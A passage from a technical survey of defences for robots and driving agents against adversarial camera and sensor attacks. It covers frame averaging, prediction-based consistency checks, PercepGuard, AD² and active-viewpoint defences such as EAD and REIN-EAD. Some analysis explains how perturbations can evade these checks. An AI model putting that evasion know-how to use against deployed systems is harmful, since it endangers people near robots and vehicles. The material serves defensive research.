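None of these tests involved navigation, and the method does not apply to an agent that predicts only its next action, such as the Habitat agents of Savva and colleagues. Combining predictions can also make performance worse. Jiang notes that π0's developers found this when they tried averaging predictions in their vision-language-action model for robot arms.

### Tests on control tasks

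The broadest comparison of means and medians uses much simpler systems. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested defences on LunarLander, in which an agent lands a small spacecraft using 8 numerical readings, and Highway, in which it drives a simulated car using 25. They trained agents with DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. The attacks were FGSM, ten-step PGD, and JSMA, which changes only the few readings that most influence the agent.

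They ran each combination at five perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05, with 120 episodes at each. If $G(\epsilon)$ is the average total reward at budget $\epsilon$ and $G_0$ is the reward without any attack or defence, the score is

$$\frac{1}{0.05\,G_0}\int_0^{0.05}G(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon .$$

A score of 1 means the agent lost no reward on average over the range of budgets. The score includes weaker attacks and a budget of zero as well as the strongest attack, so a score of 0.590 does not mean the agent kept 59% of its reward under the strongest one. The table gives the scores for a mean of the last three observations and a median of the last five.

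| System and agent | Attack | No defence | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.794 |
| LunarLander, DQN | PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.847 |
| LunarLander, DQN | JSMA | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.886 |
| LunarLander, SAC | FGSM | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| LunarLander, SAC | PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.656 |
| LunarLander, SAC | JSMA | 0.802 | 0.837 | 0.819 |
| Highway, SAC | FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.530 |
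| Highway, SAC | PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.546 |
| Highway, SAC | JSMA | 1.003 | 0.547 | 0.549 |

The only large gain was for SAC under PGD on LunarLander, where the mean filter raised the score from 0.590 to 0.752, recovering about 40% of the loss. The median filter raised it by 0.066 in the same test, and no other change on LunarLander exceeded 0.035. The paper gives no margins of error. On Highway, the attacks did not lower SAC's score, but both filters cut it by almost half, probably because the policy was trained on current readings and was now acting on old ones.

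The table leaves out PPO because its LunarLander agent was too weak for the scores to mean much, and its Highway agent was probably ignoring its readings. The Highway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every defence, including an attack that reduced SAC's score to about 0.16.

Mohan and colleagues attribute the median's smaller gains to perturbations that stay correlated over time, but correlation would weaken the mean as well. A simpler explanation is that the attacks perturbed every observation, so the median had no clean readings to select. The comparison is also unfair because the window lengths differ, and a median of five observations reacts more slowly than a mean of three.

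Two filters with more elaborate designs did far worse. One clips readings that look anomalous, and the other replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted. Both gave DQN and SAC negative scores on LunarLander under all three attacks, so these agents did worse with the defence than without it. The filters probably treated normal flight as an attack.

None of the attacks was adaptive. In the *RoAd-RL* software, the attack receives the observation and the policy but not the defence, so it optimises its perturbation for the latest observation even though the policy will act on an average of three. The 0.752 therefore measures how well averaging works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. These results are also little evidence about blurring in images, because the observations were a handful of numerical readings, with no pictures to align. Wang and colleagues found a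 similar gap in research on adversarial patches, where several of the defences they surveyed were not designed for embodied systems.

### Perturbations designed to survive averaging

Research on protecting personal videos directly tests perturbations built to survive averaging, although the roles are reversed. The person who posts a video adds a perturbation to stop video-generation models from copying their face, and someone who wants to copy it tries to filter the perturbation out. In *Disrupting Style Mimicry Attacks on Video Imagery*, Passananti, Wu and colleagues (2024) removed similar protection from videos by averaging pixels across very similar consecutive frames. Averaging around five frames worked best. They note that the averaging can be limited to regions where nothing moves, but the view from a turning robot's camera has no such regions.

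Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, developed a perturbation to resist this, using nine patterns that repeat throughout the video. Each pattern is the average of the ones before it plus a learned change, which keeps them similar. The training also rewards perturbations that still work after adjacent frames are averaged. The researchers then trained a video generator on the protected videos and used a face-recognition model to measure how closely the generated faces resembled the real person. Lower values in the table mean the perturbation worked better.

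| Perturbation | Unfiltered | After a five-frame mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to each video, with no consistency design | 0.001 | 0.463 |
| Similar patterns only | 0.061 | 0.173 |
| Training against averaging only | 0.010 | 0.224 |
| Both | 0.160 | 0.136 |

Unperturbed videos had a similarity of 0.623, so averaging almost entirely removed the effect of the perturbation that was not designed for consistency. The full method was the weakest of the four before filtering and the strongest afterwards. An attacker who expects averaging may therefore have to accept a weaker attack on undefended systems. The row for similar patterns alone also shows that a perturbation can survive a good deal of averaging without being trained against that filter.

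The videos showed people talking to a camera and the target was a video generator, so the figures don't apply to a robot moving through a building. A completely constant perturbation was not the most effective. When Huang, Hong and colleagues repeated a single pattern in every frame, the generator's encoder, which compresses several frames together, could still recover recognisable content. Ying and colleagues defeated Habitat agents with constant patterns, but those agents encoded each frame separately.

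## Comparing each observation with what the past predicts

Averaging blends earlier frames into the one that the policy receives. A robot can also keep them separate and use them to predict what its camera should show now. A large difference between the prediction and the actual frame then suggests tampering. With $G$ for the predictor and $f$ for whatever the defence compares, the procedure is

$$\hat o_t = G(o'_{t-m},\dots,o'_{t-1};\;a_{t-m},\dots,a_{t-1}), \qquad D_t = D\big(f(o'_t),\,f(\hat o_t)\big).$$

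The defence predicts the current frame from the last $m$ frames and actions, then measures the disagreement $D_t$ between the predicted and observed frames. If $D_t$ exceeds a threshold $H$, the defence raises an alarm or gives the policy the predicted frame instead of the observed one. The function $f$ may return the pixels themselves, the policy's action probabilities or the positions of detected objects, and this choice largely determines which attacks the defence can detect.

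The simplest version compares a network's outputs on neighbouring frames without making a prediction, as *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) does for video classifiers. This works when a video should keep one label throughout, but a robot's correct action may change from "forward" to "turn left" between two clean frames. Predicting the current observation solves this problem because the defence can then compare two versions of the same moment.

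### Visual Foresight

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017), Lin, Liu and colleagues applied this procedure to agents playing Atari games. Their predictor has an encoder that compresses the previous frames, a layer that combines the result with the agent's action by multiplication, and a decoder that generates the next frame. For each game, they trained it on a million frames of play by agents that took a random action 30% of the time. They first trained it to predict one step ahead, then three, then five.

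The defence runs the policy twice, once on the observed frame and once on the predicted one, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. Suppose a navigation agent used it. On the predicted frame, the policy gives "forward" 0.80, "left" 0.10, "right" 0.05 and "stop" 0.05. On the observed frame, it gives "forward" 0.10 and "stop" 0.75, with the other two unchanged. The sum is 0.70 + 0.70 = 1.40, out of a possible 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the defence would raise an alarm and the robot would go forward.

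Comparing actions is more sensitive than comparing pixels. The attacks in these tests changed each pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three-quarters of one brightness level. A predicted frame usually contains larger errors than that, so a pixel comparison would miss the perturbation. But a perturbation must change the policy's output to do any harm, so the policy amplifies a small difference in pixels into a difference in actions that is easier to detect.

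The tests covered Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man, with agents trained using DQN. The attacks were FGSM, an iterative version, and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based method. In the detection tests, the attacker perturbed each frame with a probability of one half, and Lin and colleagues counted only the perturbations that changed the agent's action. They measured precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of attacks that raised an alarm). Visual Foresight compared favourably with three detectors designed for single images. One of these was an autoencoder, which reconstructs the current frame, built from the same network without the part that handles actions. Visual Foresight's advantage over this autoencoder is the best evidence that the past frames and actions improved detection, beyond any benefit from the extra network.

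In another test, the attacks lasted for 200 frames in a row, so the predictor soon had only attacked frames as input. The distance between the action distributions still rose during the attack and fell afterwards. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the perturbation had little effect on the predictor because the attacker had computed it to mislead the policy. When the attacker perturbed a large share of the frames, acting on the predicted frames also kept the agents' scores high, whereas taking a random action after each alarm did not.

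The defence depends on accurate predictions. In Pong, Lin and colleagues compared versions of the predictor saved after 40,000 to 640,000 training iterations, and detection improved as the prediction error fell. They considered the method suitable for games and controlled robotics settings, but difficult to extend to places where appearance varies and what happens next is uncertain. They also assumed that the attacker did not know about the defence.

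All three attacks compute a new perturbation for each frame. A universal perturbation, which adds the same pattern to every frame, might have produced a different result. Pong's background never moves, so the pattern would look like part of it, and a predictor that copies the background from earlier frames would probably copy the pattern too. The policy would then receive the same perturbation in both the observed and the predicted frame, and its outputs would agree.

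Predictors for moving robots have improved a great deal since 2017. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes several that generate the views a navigation agent would see after each candidate action. A predictor that learns how observations change with the agent's actions is called a world model. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses one to monitor a robot, comparing predicted states with later measurements and applying a threshold to the error. A fixed threshold was enough because the error of a fully trained model stayed mostly flat until something changed. But the method is meant to detect situations the robot did not encounter in training, and no attacker was choosing changes that would keep the error below the threshold.

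### Rebuilding a frame from its neighbours

A video predictor does not need the agent's actions as input if it can measure the motion in the images. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) estimates the optical flow between an earlier frame and the current one, adds a little random noise to the flow, and moves the earlier frame's pixels accordingly. This produces a "pseudo frame" that approximates the current frame. *AdvIT* then runs the network on the pseudo frame and the current frame and measures how well the outputs agree. For an object detector, it measures how much the boxes in the two frames overlap. Repeating this with up to five earlier frames gives a more reliable score.

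All the tests were on video tasks. For attacks on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, the area under the curve (AUC) was 100%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame looks more inconsistent than a randomly chosen clean one. For human poses and object detection, the AUC was at least 97% in the standard tests. The table gives the AUC for object detection, in percent, as the attacker's budget grows. Pixel values range from 0 to 255.

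| Earlier frames used | Budget 2 | Budget 16 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3 | 88.3 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 95.5 | 91.2 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 95.15 |

Larger perturbations were harder to detect. This may be because a stronger perturbation in the earlier frame keeps its effect after the defence moves the pixels, so both outputs are wrong in similar ways.

Unlike Visual Foresight, AdvIT hardly depends on the accuracy of its reconstructions. In segmentation, when Xiao and colleagues used five earlier frames instead of one, the error of the pseudo frames rose by about 30%, but the AUC stayed at 100%. The attacks replaced most of the picture's labels, in one case with the text "ICCV 2019", so a rough reconstruction was enough to detect them. A navigation policy returns only four probabilities, and forcing one wrong turn changes these no more than an ordinary prediction error might. Detection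 would therefore probably be less reliable on a robot.

Xiao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack and report that the detection rate barely changed. That attack optimised only the perturbation of the current frame, so it could change the pseudo frame only by misleading the motion estimate. An attacker on a robot's camera cable could alter the earlier frames as well. Speed is also a limit, because the check takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds and only the faster end of that range keeps up with 30 frames per second.

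The same reconstruction can also repair the input. *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022) adjusts an attacked video until each frame, moved according to the flow, matches the next one. But both methods depend on the flow estimate, and *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) disrupted flow networks with a printed pattern placed in a real scene. Classical flow methods, which do not use neural networks, withstood these attacks, so they may be the better choice for a security check.

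### What remains after correcting for motion

A short calculation shows which perturbations such a check can detect. Let $W$ be the operation that moves every pixel of the previous frame to where the same point of the scene should appear now. Assume that nothing in the scene moves, that the light is constant and surfaces look equally bright from every side, and that the robot knows its own movement and the depth of every pixel exactly. Then $o_t = W o_{t-1}$ wherever both frames show the same surface. With perturbations in both frames, the difference, or residue, is

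$$r_t = o'_t - W o'_{t-1} = \delta_t - W\delta_{t-1}.$$

The scene cancels out and only the perturbations remain. What follows is reasoning from this formula, not an experimental result.

A frame-wise perturbation leaves a large residue. Suppose the attacker uses FGSM with a budget of 8 brightness levels, which changes every pixel by +8 or −8, and the signs in successive frames are unrelated. The residue is then 0 for half of the pixels and 16 levels for the other half.

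A universal pattern $d$ leaves $d - Wd$, the pattern minus a shifted copy of itself. When the robot stands still, there is no shift and no residue. When it moves, a fine random pattern leaves about as much as a frame-wise perturbation, but a smooth one leaves less. If the pattern is a wave with amplitude $A$ and wavelength $\lambda$, and the local shift is $s$ pixels along the wave, the residue is another wave with amplitude

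$$2A\,\Big|\sin\frac{\pi s}{\lambda}\Big|.$$

If a smooth perturbation has an amplitude of 8 levels and a wavelength of 256 pixels, the full width of Habitat's image, a 10-degree turn shifts the centre by about 23 pixels and leaves a residue of 4.5 levels. A forward step towards a wall 5 m away shifts a point halfway to the edge by about 3 pixels and leaves only 0.6 levels, which ordinary camera noise could hide. The haze-like noise in AdvNav is closer to this smooth case than to the random one. A uniform change in brightness leaves no residue.

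A texture fixed to the scene moves with the surface it is on, so $\delta_t = W\delta_{t-1}$ and the residue is zero. Exceptions include a glossy print, which changes with the viewing angle, and a poster that someone puts up while the robot is watching, which produces a residue only when it appears.

For a temporally coupled perturbation, it helps to split the residue in two:

$$r_t = (\delta_t-\delta_{t-1}) + (\delta_{t-1}-W\delta_{t-1}).$$

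The limit $\kappa$ applies only to the first part. The second part is what a universal pattern would leave, so an attacker cannot hide a perturbation from a moving robot by changing it slowly, but could hide it by moving it along with the scene.

The assumptions are strict, and breaking them adds residue even without an attack. At an edge between a dark door frame of brightness 50 and a white wall of brightness 200, a one-pixel alignment error causes a difference of 150 levels, far more than the 16 from the FGSM example. A defender can ignore edges or average over larger areas, but both make the check less sensitive.

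A defence can instead compare the policy's outputs on the observed and predicted frames. Under the same assumptions, the policy receives $o_t+\delta_t$ in the observed frame and $o_t+W\delta_{t-1}$ in the predicted one, so the alarm depends on whether the old perturbation still has the same effect after the shift. A perturbation computed for one exact frame may well lose its effect. A universal pattern has to work on many different views, so it might also work after moving 23 pixels. If it did, the policy would make the same mistake on both frames and the defence would not raise an alarm, even if the pixels differed greatly.

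### Checking objects instead of pixels

An altered object can pass every check on its pixels, but the agent's interpretation of it may still conflict with how the object moves. Research on self-driving cars has applied this idea to several kinds of sensor, including LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. An attacker can inject false points to create a "ghost" car. A prototype from 2021 predicts how objects will move from earlier scans and checks whether each newly detected object fits those predictions. It detected over 98% of spoofed cars and processed about 41 scans per second.

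*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues) applies the idea to camera images with a system called PercepGuard. An object detector labels each object and draws a box around it in every frame. PercepGuard feeds the position, height and width of the successive boxes to a small recurrent network, which classifies the object from these alone. If the result differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. An attacker who puts a screen on the back of a car may get the detector to label the car a person, but the boxes remain wide and keep moving at the speed of traffic.

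About five frames were enough for a decision. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but the videos they used had five frames per second, so the five frames covered most of a second. A car moves much less in 0.17 seconds, so the network might need more frames at the higher rate.

The table gives the share of successful misclassifications that PercepGuard detected. The attacker used patches to get cars misclassified as people in images of 416 by 416 pixels. BDD100K contains real driving videos. The CARLA version of PercepGuard also received the speed of its own car and the relative speed of the object.

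| Data | Attacker | Area or sensors altered | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Unaware of the defence | 60 × 60 patch | 100 |
| BDD100K | Adaptive | 20 × 20 patch | 98.74 |
| BDD100K | Adaptive | 60 × 60 patch | 85.67 |
| BDD100K | Adaptive | Over half the image | 42.35 |
| CARLA, with speeds | Adaptive | 60 × 60 patch | 99.35 |
| CARLA, with speeds | Adaptive | Patch and LiDAR | 97.88 |
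| CARLA, with speeds | Adaptive | Patch and speed sensor | 85.26 |
| CARLA, with speeds | Adaptive | Patch, LiDAR and speed sensor | 72.74 |

Man and colleagues attribute the rise from 86% to 99% to the added speeds, but the two figures also come from different datasets, one real and one simulated. The drop from 99% to 85% when the attacker also falsifies the speed sensor is better evidence that the speeds help, because everything else stays the same. The check is much harder for an attacker to satisfy when it includes a reading the attacker can't change.

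PercepGuard also detected 43 of 45 attacks in tests that involved driving behind a vehicle with a screen on its back or images projected onto it. Both failures occurred at 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. Indoor robots may face the same problem, because they often move at about walking pace. Most of the objects that matter to them are also stationary. A television and a framed picture follow the same path across the image as the robot passes, so PercepGuard cannot tell them apart by the motion of their bounding boxes.

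PercepGuard has done worse in other researchers' tests. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.781 on 147 sequences of cars disguised as pedestrians. By comparison, a detection rate of 99% with 5% false alarms would give an F1 score of about 0.97 if half of the sequences were clean. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacks, because the attacker shifted the boxes slightly and left the labels unchanged. It was not designed for such attacks. *FlyTrap* (2025) attacked drones that follow a target and deliberately kept the boxes plausible. It triggered PercepGuard in only 2.8% of cases.

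A language model can compare labels in a similar way. In a case study from *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a driving agent had data from seven frames. The first three contained a stop sign, which the attacker changed to a speed-limit sign from the fourth frame onwards. The agent detected the change and slowed down. It would have had no change to detect if the attack had begun before the sign came into view.

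### Learned consistency across cameras

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to judge consistency without predicting anything explicitly. The network takes images from three cameras with overlapping views, at two moments 0.05 seconds apart. Convolutional layers reduce each image to 64 numbers. One transformer layer then compares the cameras with each other, and another compares the two moments. The network labels the result either "benign" or as one of three attacks.

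Those attacks are blur, which sound waves can cause by shaking the camera's stabiliser; a digital attack that adds ghost objects within a fixed budget; and electromagnetic interference, which draws coloured strips across the image. The interference is the signal injection that gives an attacker such coarse control over pixels. Sahu and colleagues simulated it in CARLA to measure how much it could harm two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on one 1,130 m route. The table gives driving scores, which are the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with every collision or traffic violation. Without interference, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.24.

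| Severity | Frames affected | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | All | 12.96 | 70.00 |
| Low | Every 4th | 12.96 | 100.00 |
| Low | Every 11th | 60.00 | 60.00 |
| Medium | All | 69.89 | 100.00 |
| Medium | Every 4th | 100.00 | 42.00 |
| Medium | Every 11th | 21.60 | 70.00 |
| High | All | 0.26 | 60.00 |
| High | Every 4th | 100.00 | 12.60 |
| High | Every 11th | 21.60 | 100.00 |

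Under the strongest continuous interference, Transfuser got stuck after about 3 m, so disrupting such an agent evidently does not require precise control of the pixels. The other results show no clear pattern, and Interfuser sometimes did better with interference than without it. Each score probably comes from a single run. A collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and the scores of 12.96 and 21.60 are exactly what a complete route would get with four and three such collisions, respectively. An average over several runs would rarely match these values exactly.

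The detector made no errors on 4,450 test samples from a route it had not seen in training. Its closest competitor, CyberDet, was 98.1% accurate with about twenty times as many parameters. However, the training data contained the same three attacks as the test data, so the result doesn't show that the detector would recognise other attacks.

These results may not show that AD² relies on consistency between frames. The samples included all four combinations of clean and attacked frames, and the correct label depended only on the second frame. A change from a clean frame to an attacked one is as inconsistent as the reverse, but only the first is labelled an attack, so the network must recognise which frame looks corrupted. A simple measure of sharpness, with no comparison between frames, detected every blurred sample. AD² may therefore work mainly by recognising blur and coloured strips, which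 helps against these attacks but would not help against perturbations that look different. Sahu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. They argue that adapting to it would require very precise acoustic or electromagnetic signals.

Habitat's standard agent has only one camera, so it couldn't use the comparison between cameras. For a robot with several cameras, that comparison has an advantage over any check across time. The images come from the same moment, so a person walking past does not make them inconsistent.

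### False alarms over a whole episode

A detector that looks reliable on single frames may be unusable over a whole episode. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of clean frames, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is

$$1-0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

Over Habitat's maximum of 500 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 99%. To keep that chance below 5% over 200 steps, the detector would have to raise a false alarm on no more than about one frame in 3,900. PercepGuard's 5% false alarm rate applies to each tracked object instead of each frame, so a car that passes 20 objects would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

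False alarms are unlikely to be independent, since whatever causes a prediction error in one frame is usually still there in the next. If false alarms still occurred at 1% of steps but came in runs of five, a run would begin at 0.2% of steps, and about 33% of 200-step episodes would contain at least one. That is fewer than with independent alarms, but still far too many for a robot that calls for help each time.

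A network's output can change from one frame to the next even when the images are clean. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time* (2021) tested more than 47 image classifiers on similar frames from the same videos and found that small natural changes reduced their accuracy, with median drops of 16% and 10% on two datasets. A defence that compares outputs between frames will flag some of these natural changes as attacks.

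A common remedy is to wait for several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes this for self-driving cars and links the waiting time to the number of frames for which the object tracker keeps a lost object in memory. An attack shorter than that has little effect on the tracker. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm in 200 steps to about 0.02%, but the requirement would not help if errors came in runs of five.

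Waiting also gives the attacker time, which matters most for a false "stop". A designer could let the robot act on a single suspicious frame when it turns or moves, but require several consistent frames before it declares that it has arrived.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the robot responds. If the robot halts at an alarm, an attacker who can trigger alarms can keep it from working, which may be easier than steering it.

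### People, doorways and unseen rooms

Replacing a suspect frame with a prediction is dangerous when the real scene has changed. If a person steps out from behind a cupboard, the predicted frame still shows an empty corridor, because the person was not in any earlier frame. The policy would turn away on the real frame and go forward on the predicted one. Because the two outputs differ so much, the defence treats the person as a perturbation, and the robot moves 0.25 m towards them. In an Atari game, a mistake like this loses a few points. A robot among people should use the prediction only to raise an alarm, or choose the more cautious of the two actions.

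Moving people also cause errors after they come into view. A predictor can extend their path, but they may stop or turn, and their movement uncovers parts of the wall that no recent frame showed. The robot's own movement also reveals new areas at the edge of the image, and a step through a doorway may reveal a whole room at once.

Earlier frames cannot determine what is in a room the robot has not seen before. The defence may exclude the new area from the comparison, which leaves that area open to attack, or it may use a generative model to predict what the area looks like. Pathdreamer, one of the predictors described in *World Model for Robot Learning*, produces plausible panoramas of places the robot has not visited. These panoramas help with planning, but they are weak evidence against a real frame. If the model predicts a bed and the camera shows a desk, the desk is more likely to be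 real. The check becomes more useful when the robot returns to a place it has already seen, provided nobody had altered the room before the first visit.

### Predictions made from perturbed frames

When an attack lasts for several frames, predicting from the observed frames carries the perturbation into the prediction through the term $W\delta_{t-1}$. The defence can instead replace suspect frames with its own predictions and continue from those, but then small errors accumulate. For example, if the robot misjudges each of ten turns by one degree in the same direction, the predicted view will be off by 10 degrees, or 23 pixels at the centre of the image, and the defence would probably classify a clean frame as an attack.

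*NavWAM* (2026) reports a failure on a real robot with no attacker involved. The model predicts future camera views together with the actions that lead to them. In one run, its predictions matched the camera up to step 8, but by step 12 the robot had turned too far left, probably because of wheel friction. From this unexpected view, the model predicted a future that did not fit the scene, and the robot acted on that prediction and collided. The model's predictions also get worse close to obstacles and in visually ambiguous places. A detection threshold low enough to catch subtle attacks would raise false alarms in those places, where it matters most whether the camera is reliable.

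Agents like NavWAM also weaken the assumption behind Visual Foresight that a perturbation computed against the policy has little effect on the predictor. In 2017, the policy and the predictor were separate networks. *TAPDreamer* (2026), which develops adversarial patches against models of the newer type, describes a design in which one visual encoder feeds both the prediction of future views and the choice of actions. A patch that misleads the encoder can therefore corrupt both sides of the comparison. A separately trained predictor would avoid this, but the robot would have to run a second large model.

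## Moving to look again

The defences described so far use whatever views the robot's route provides. A robot can also move deliberately to get a better view. If a patch fools the network when the robot faces a television head-on, the robot can move to the side and look again.

### Why another viewpoint can help

A patch on a surface passes the motion checks because it moves with that surface. But an attacker has to optimise the patch for some range of viewpoints, and it may stop working outside that range.

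Suppose a network must decide between "television" and "picture", starts with no preference, and treats each view as independent evidence. From the front, the patch makes it favour "picture" by 9 to 1. Two views from the side, where the patch has no effect, each favour "television" by 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 16 to 9 in favour of "television", a probability of 64%. If the patch worked from all three viewpoints, the odds would be 729 to 1 in favour of "picture", and the extra views would make the network more confident in the wrong answer.

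The robot also needs a way to choose its next viewpoint. One approach is to pick the viewpoint expected to reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the most. With two possible labels, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 90%. The robot would therefore choose a viewpoint expected to take it from the first state to the second, a reduction of 0.53 bits, over one expected to reduce entropy by 0.1 bits.

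### Embodied Active Defense

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, built this idea into a system called EAD, which has two networks:

$$(\hat y_t, b_t)=f(o'_t,\,b_{t-1}), \qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid b_t).$$

The perception network $f$ takes the current image and the belief $b_{t-1}$, an internal summary of the earlier views. It returns a label $\hat y_t$ and an updated belief. The movement policy $\pi$ maps this belief to a camera movement, and the cycle repeats for up to four views. In the face-recognition version, an existing network that EAD leaves unchanged turns each image into 512 numbers, and a transformer combines the sequence.

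Wu and colleagues train the movement policy with a differentiable renderer, so an error in the label after a move produces a gradient for the move. They first train the perception network on randomly chosen views, because an untrained network would give the policy useless guidance. In the face version, 40% of the training data contains patches of random noise, which keeps the system from specialising in one attack's patterns.

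The policy this aims for is greedy. At each step it picks the move with the largest immediate reduction in uncertainty about the label $y$:

$$\max_\pi\;\big[H(y\mid b_{t-1})-H(y\mid b_{t-1},o_t)\big].$$

The paper derives this for one training loss, assuming unlimited data and network capacity. The face experiments used a simpler loss, so the derivation explains the idea but does not guarantee anything about the trained system.

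### Planning several views ahead

EAD's successor, REIN-EAD, replaces the greedy choice with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues report that EAD often returned to viewpoints it had already tried, including ones where the patch worked well. EAD also needed a differentiable renderer, which rules out most realistic simulators and the real world.

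A greedy policy can fail to reach the best view. Suppose the loss, which measures how wrong the label is, starts at 2.0. One route round the object lowers it to 1.5 and then 1.4. Another raises it to 2.2, because the next view is poor, and then lowers it to 0.3. A greedy policy takes the first route because its first step gives the lower loss.

REIN-EAD judges the whole sequence by the loss after the last view, plus a penalty for remaining uncertainty. To give the policy feedback along the way, it rewards each move by

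$$r_t=\mathcal L(\hat y_{t-1},y)-\gamma\,\mathcal L(\hat y_t,y).$$

The intermediate losses cancel in the discounted sum of these rewards, leaving $\mathcal L(\hat y_0,y)-\gamma^H\mathcal L(\hat y_H,y)$, where $H$ is the number of steps. A temporary setback therefore doesn't reduce the total reward if the final label is good. The policy learns by trial and error with PPO, which needs no gradient from the renderer. This let Yang, Wu and colleagues extend the sequence from 4 steps to 16. They also replaced the random-noise patches with adversarial ones computed in advance with PGD.

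The proposed policy provably gains at least as much information over the whole sequence as the greedy one. This follows almost directly from its definition as the policy that gains the most.

The reward uses the correct label, which seems to improve the defence. When the researchers rewarded the agent only for becoming more certain, a patch designed for many viewpoints succeeded in 11.42% of face-recognition tests, compared with 7.37% against the full method. That difference is only about four pairs of faces, but the researchers suggest that the simpler reward encourages confident mistakes.

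### Results on faces

In the face tests, the attacker puts patterned glasses on a 3D model of a head. The glasses cover 8% of the image. In an impersonation attack, the attacker tries to make the system mistake the wearer for a particular other person. In a dodging attack, the attacker tries to stop the system from recognising the wearer. The camera can move around the head by about 20 degrees to either side and 14 degrees up or down. These limits stop it from moving to where the glasses are out of sight.

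The table gives attack success rates in percent, from about 100 pairs of faces. MIM optimises the patch for a single image, while 3DAdv optimises it for viewpoints up to 15 degrees off centre. "Worst case" is the highest rate among the attacks tried, including adaptive ones. PatchZero, a defence for single images, finds the patch and blanks it out. The version in the table was trained on adversarial patches.

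| Defence | Impersonation, MIM | Impersonation, 3DAdv | Impersonation, worst case | Dodging, MIM | Dodging, 3DAdv | Dodging, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 89.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.00 | 100.00 |
| PatchZero | 3.13 | 27.34 | 98.99 | 6.12 | 20.41 | 98.00 |
| EAD | 4.12 | 7.21 | 9.38 | 0.00 | 13.68 | 22.11 |
| REIN-EAD | 2.10 | 7.37 | 7.37 | 1.04 | 13.54 | 14.43 |

In some of the papers' other tables, the two 3DAdv figures for the undefended system (89 and 98) are swapped. Neither defence reduced accuracy on clean faces, which was 88.86% with no defence, 90.45% with EAD and 89.03% with REIN-EAD.

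Both papers claim to cut attack success by 95%. For EAD on faces, that figure covers attacks not seen in training but excludes adaptive ones. The best adaptive dodging attack still succeeded 22% of the time. Attacks with larger patches also succeeded more often. When the glasses covered 12% of the image, 3DAdv dodging succeeded in about 34% of tests against either system.

A comparison of partial versions shows where the protection comes from. The figures are impersonation success rates in percent.

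| Version | MIM | 3DAdv | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recogniser, random views combined | 4.17 | 76.77 | 76.77 |
| Recurrent perception, random views | 18.13 | 30.77 | 31.13 |
| EAD without patches in training | 3.09 | 11.34 | 15.63 |
| EAD | 4.12 | 7.21 | 8.33 |
| REIN-EAD without patches in training | 2.12 | 12.77 | 6.38 |
| REIN-EAD | 2.10 | 7.37 | 4.21 |

Combining a few random views is enough to defend against a patch made for one viewpoint, but it barely helps against 3DAdv, where learned perception and learned movement each make a large difference. The gain from reinforcement learning is harder to judge. REIN-EAD does no better than EAD against 3DAdv. It does better against the adaptive attack, but it also uses four times as many views, and the papers do not separate the effect of the extra views from that of reinforcement learning.

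### Objects and cars

A second test used 1,192 scanned objects in 176 classes. REIN-EAD could view each object from up to 90 degrees to either side and from directly above. The patch covered 20% of the object's bounding box as seen from the front, and the strongest standard attack, MeshAdv, optimised it across this range of viewpoints. MeshAdv succeeded in 96.19% of tests on the undefended classifier and 4.34% on REIN-EAD. An adaptive attack raised the rate on REIN-EAD to 28.96%, compared with 45.08% for the best of the other defences.

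REIN-EAD's failures included a green doll with a patch over its face, which it kept classifying as broccoli, and a half-eaten apple with a patch, for which it never reached a stable classification. Moving the camera cannot recover a feature that the patch covers from every useful angle.

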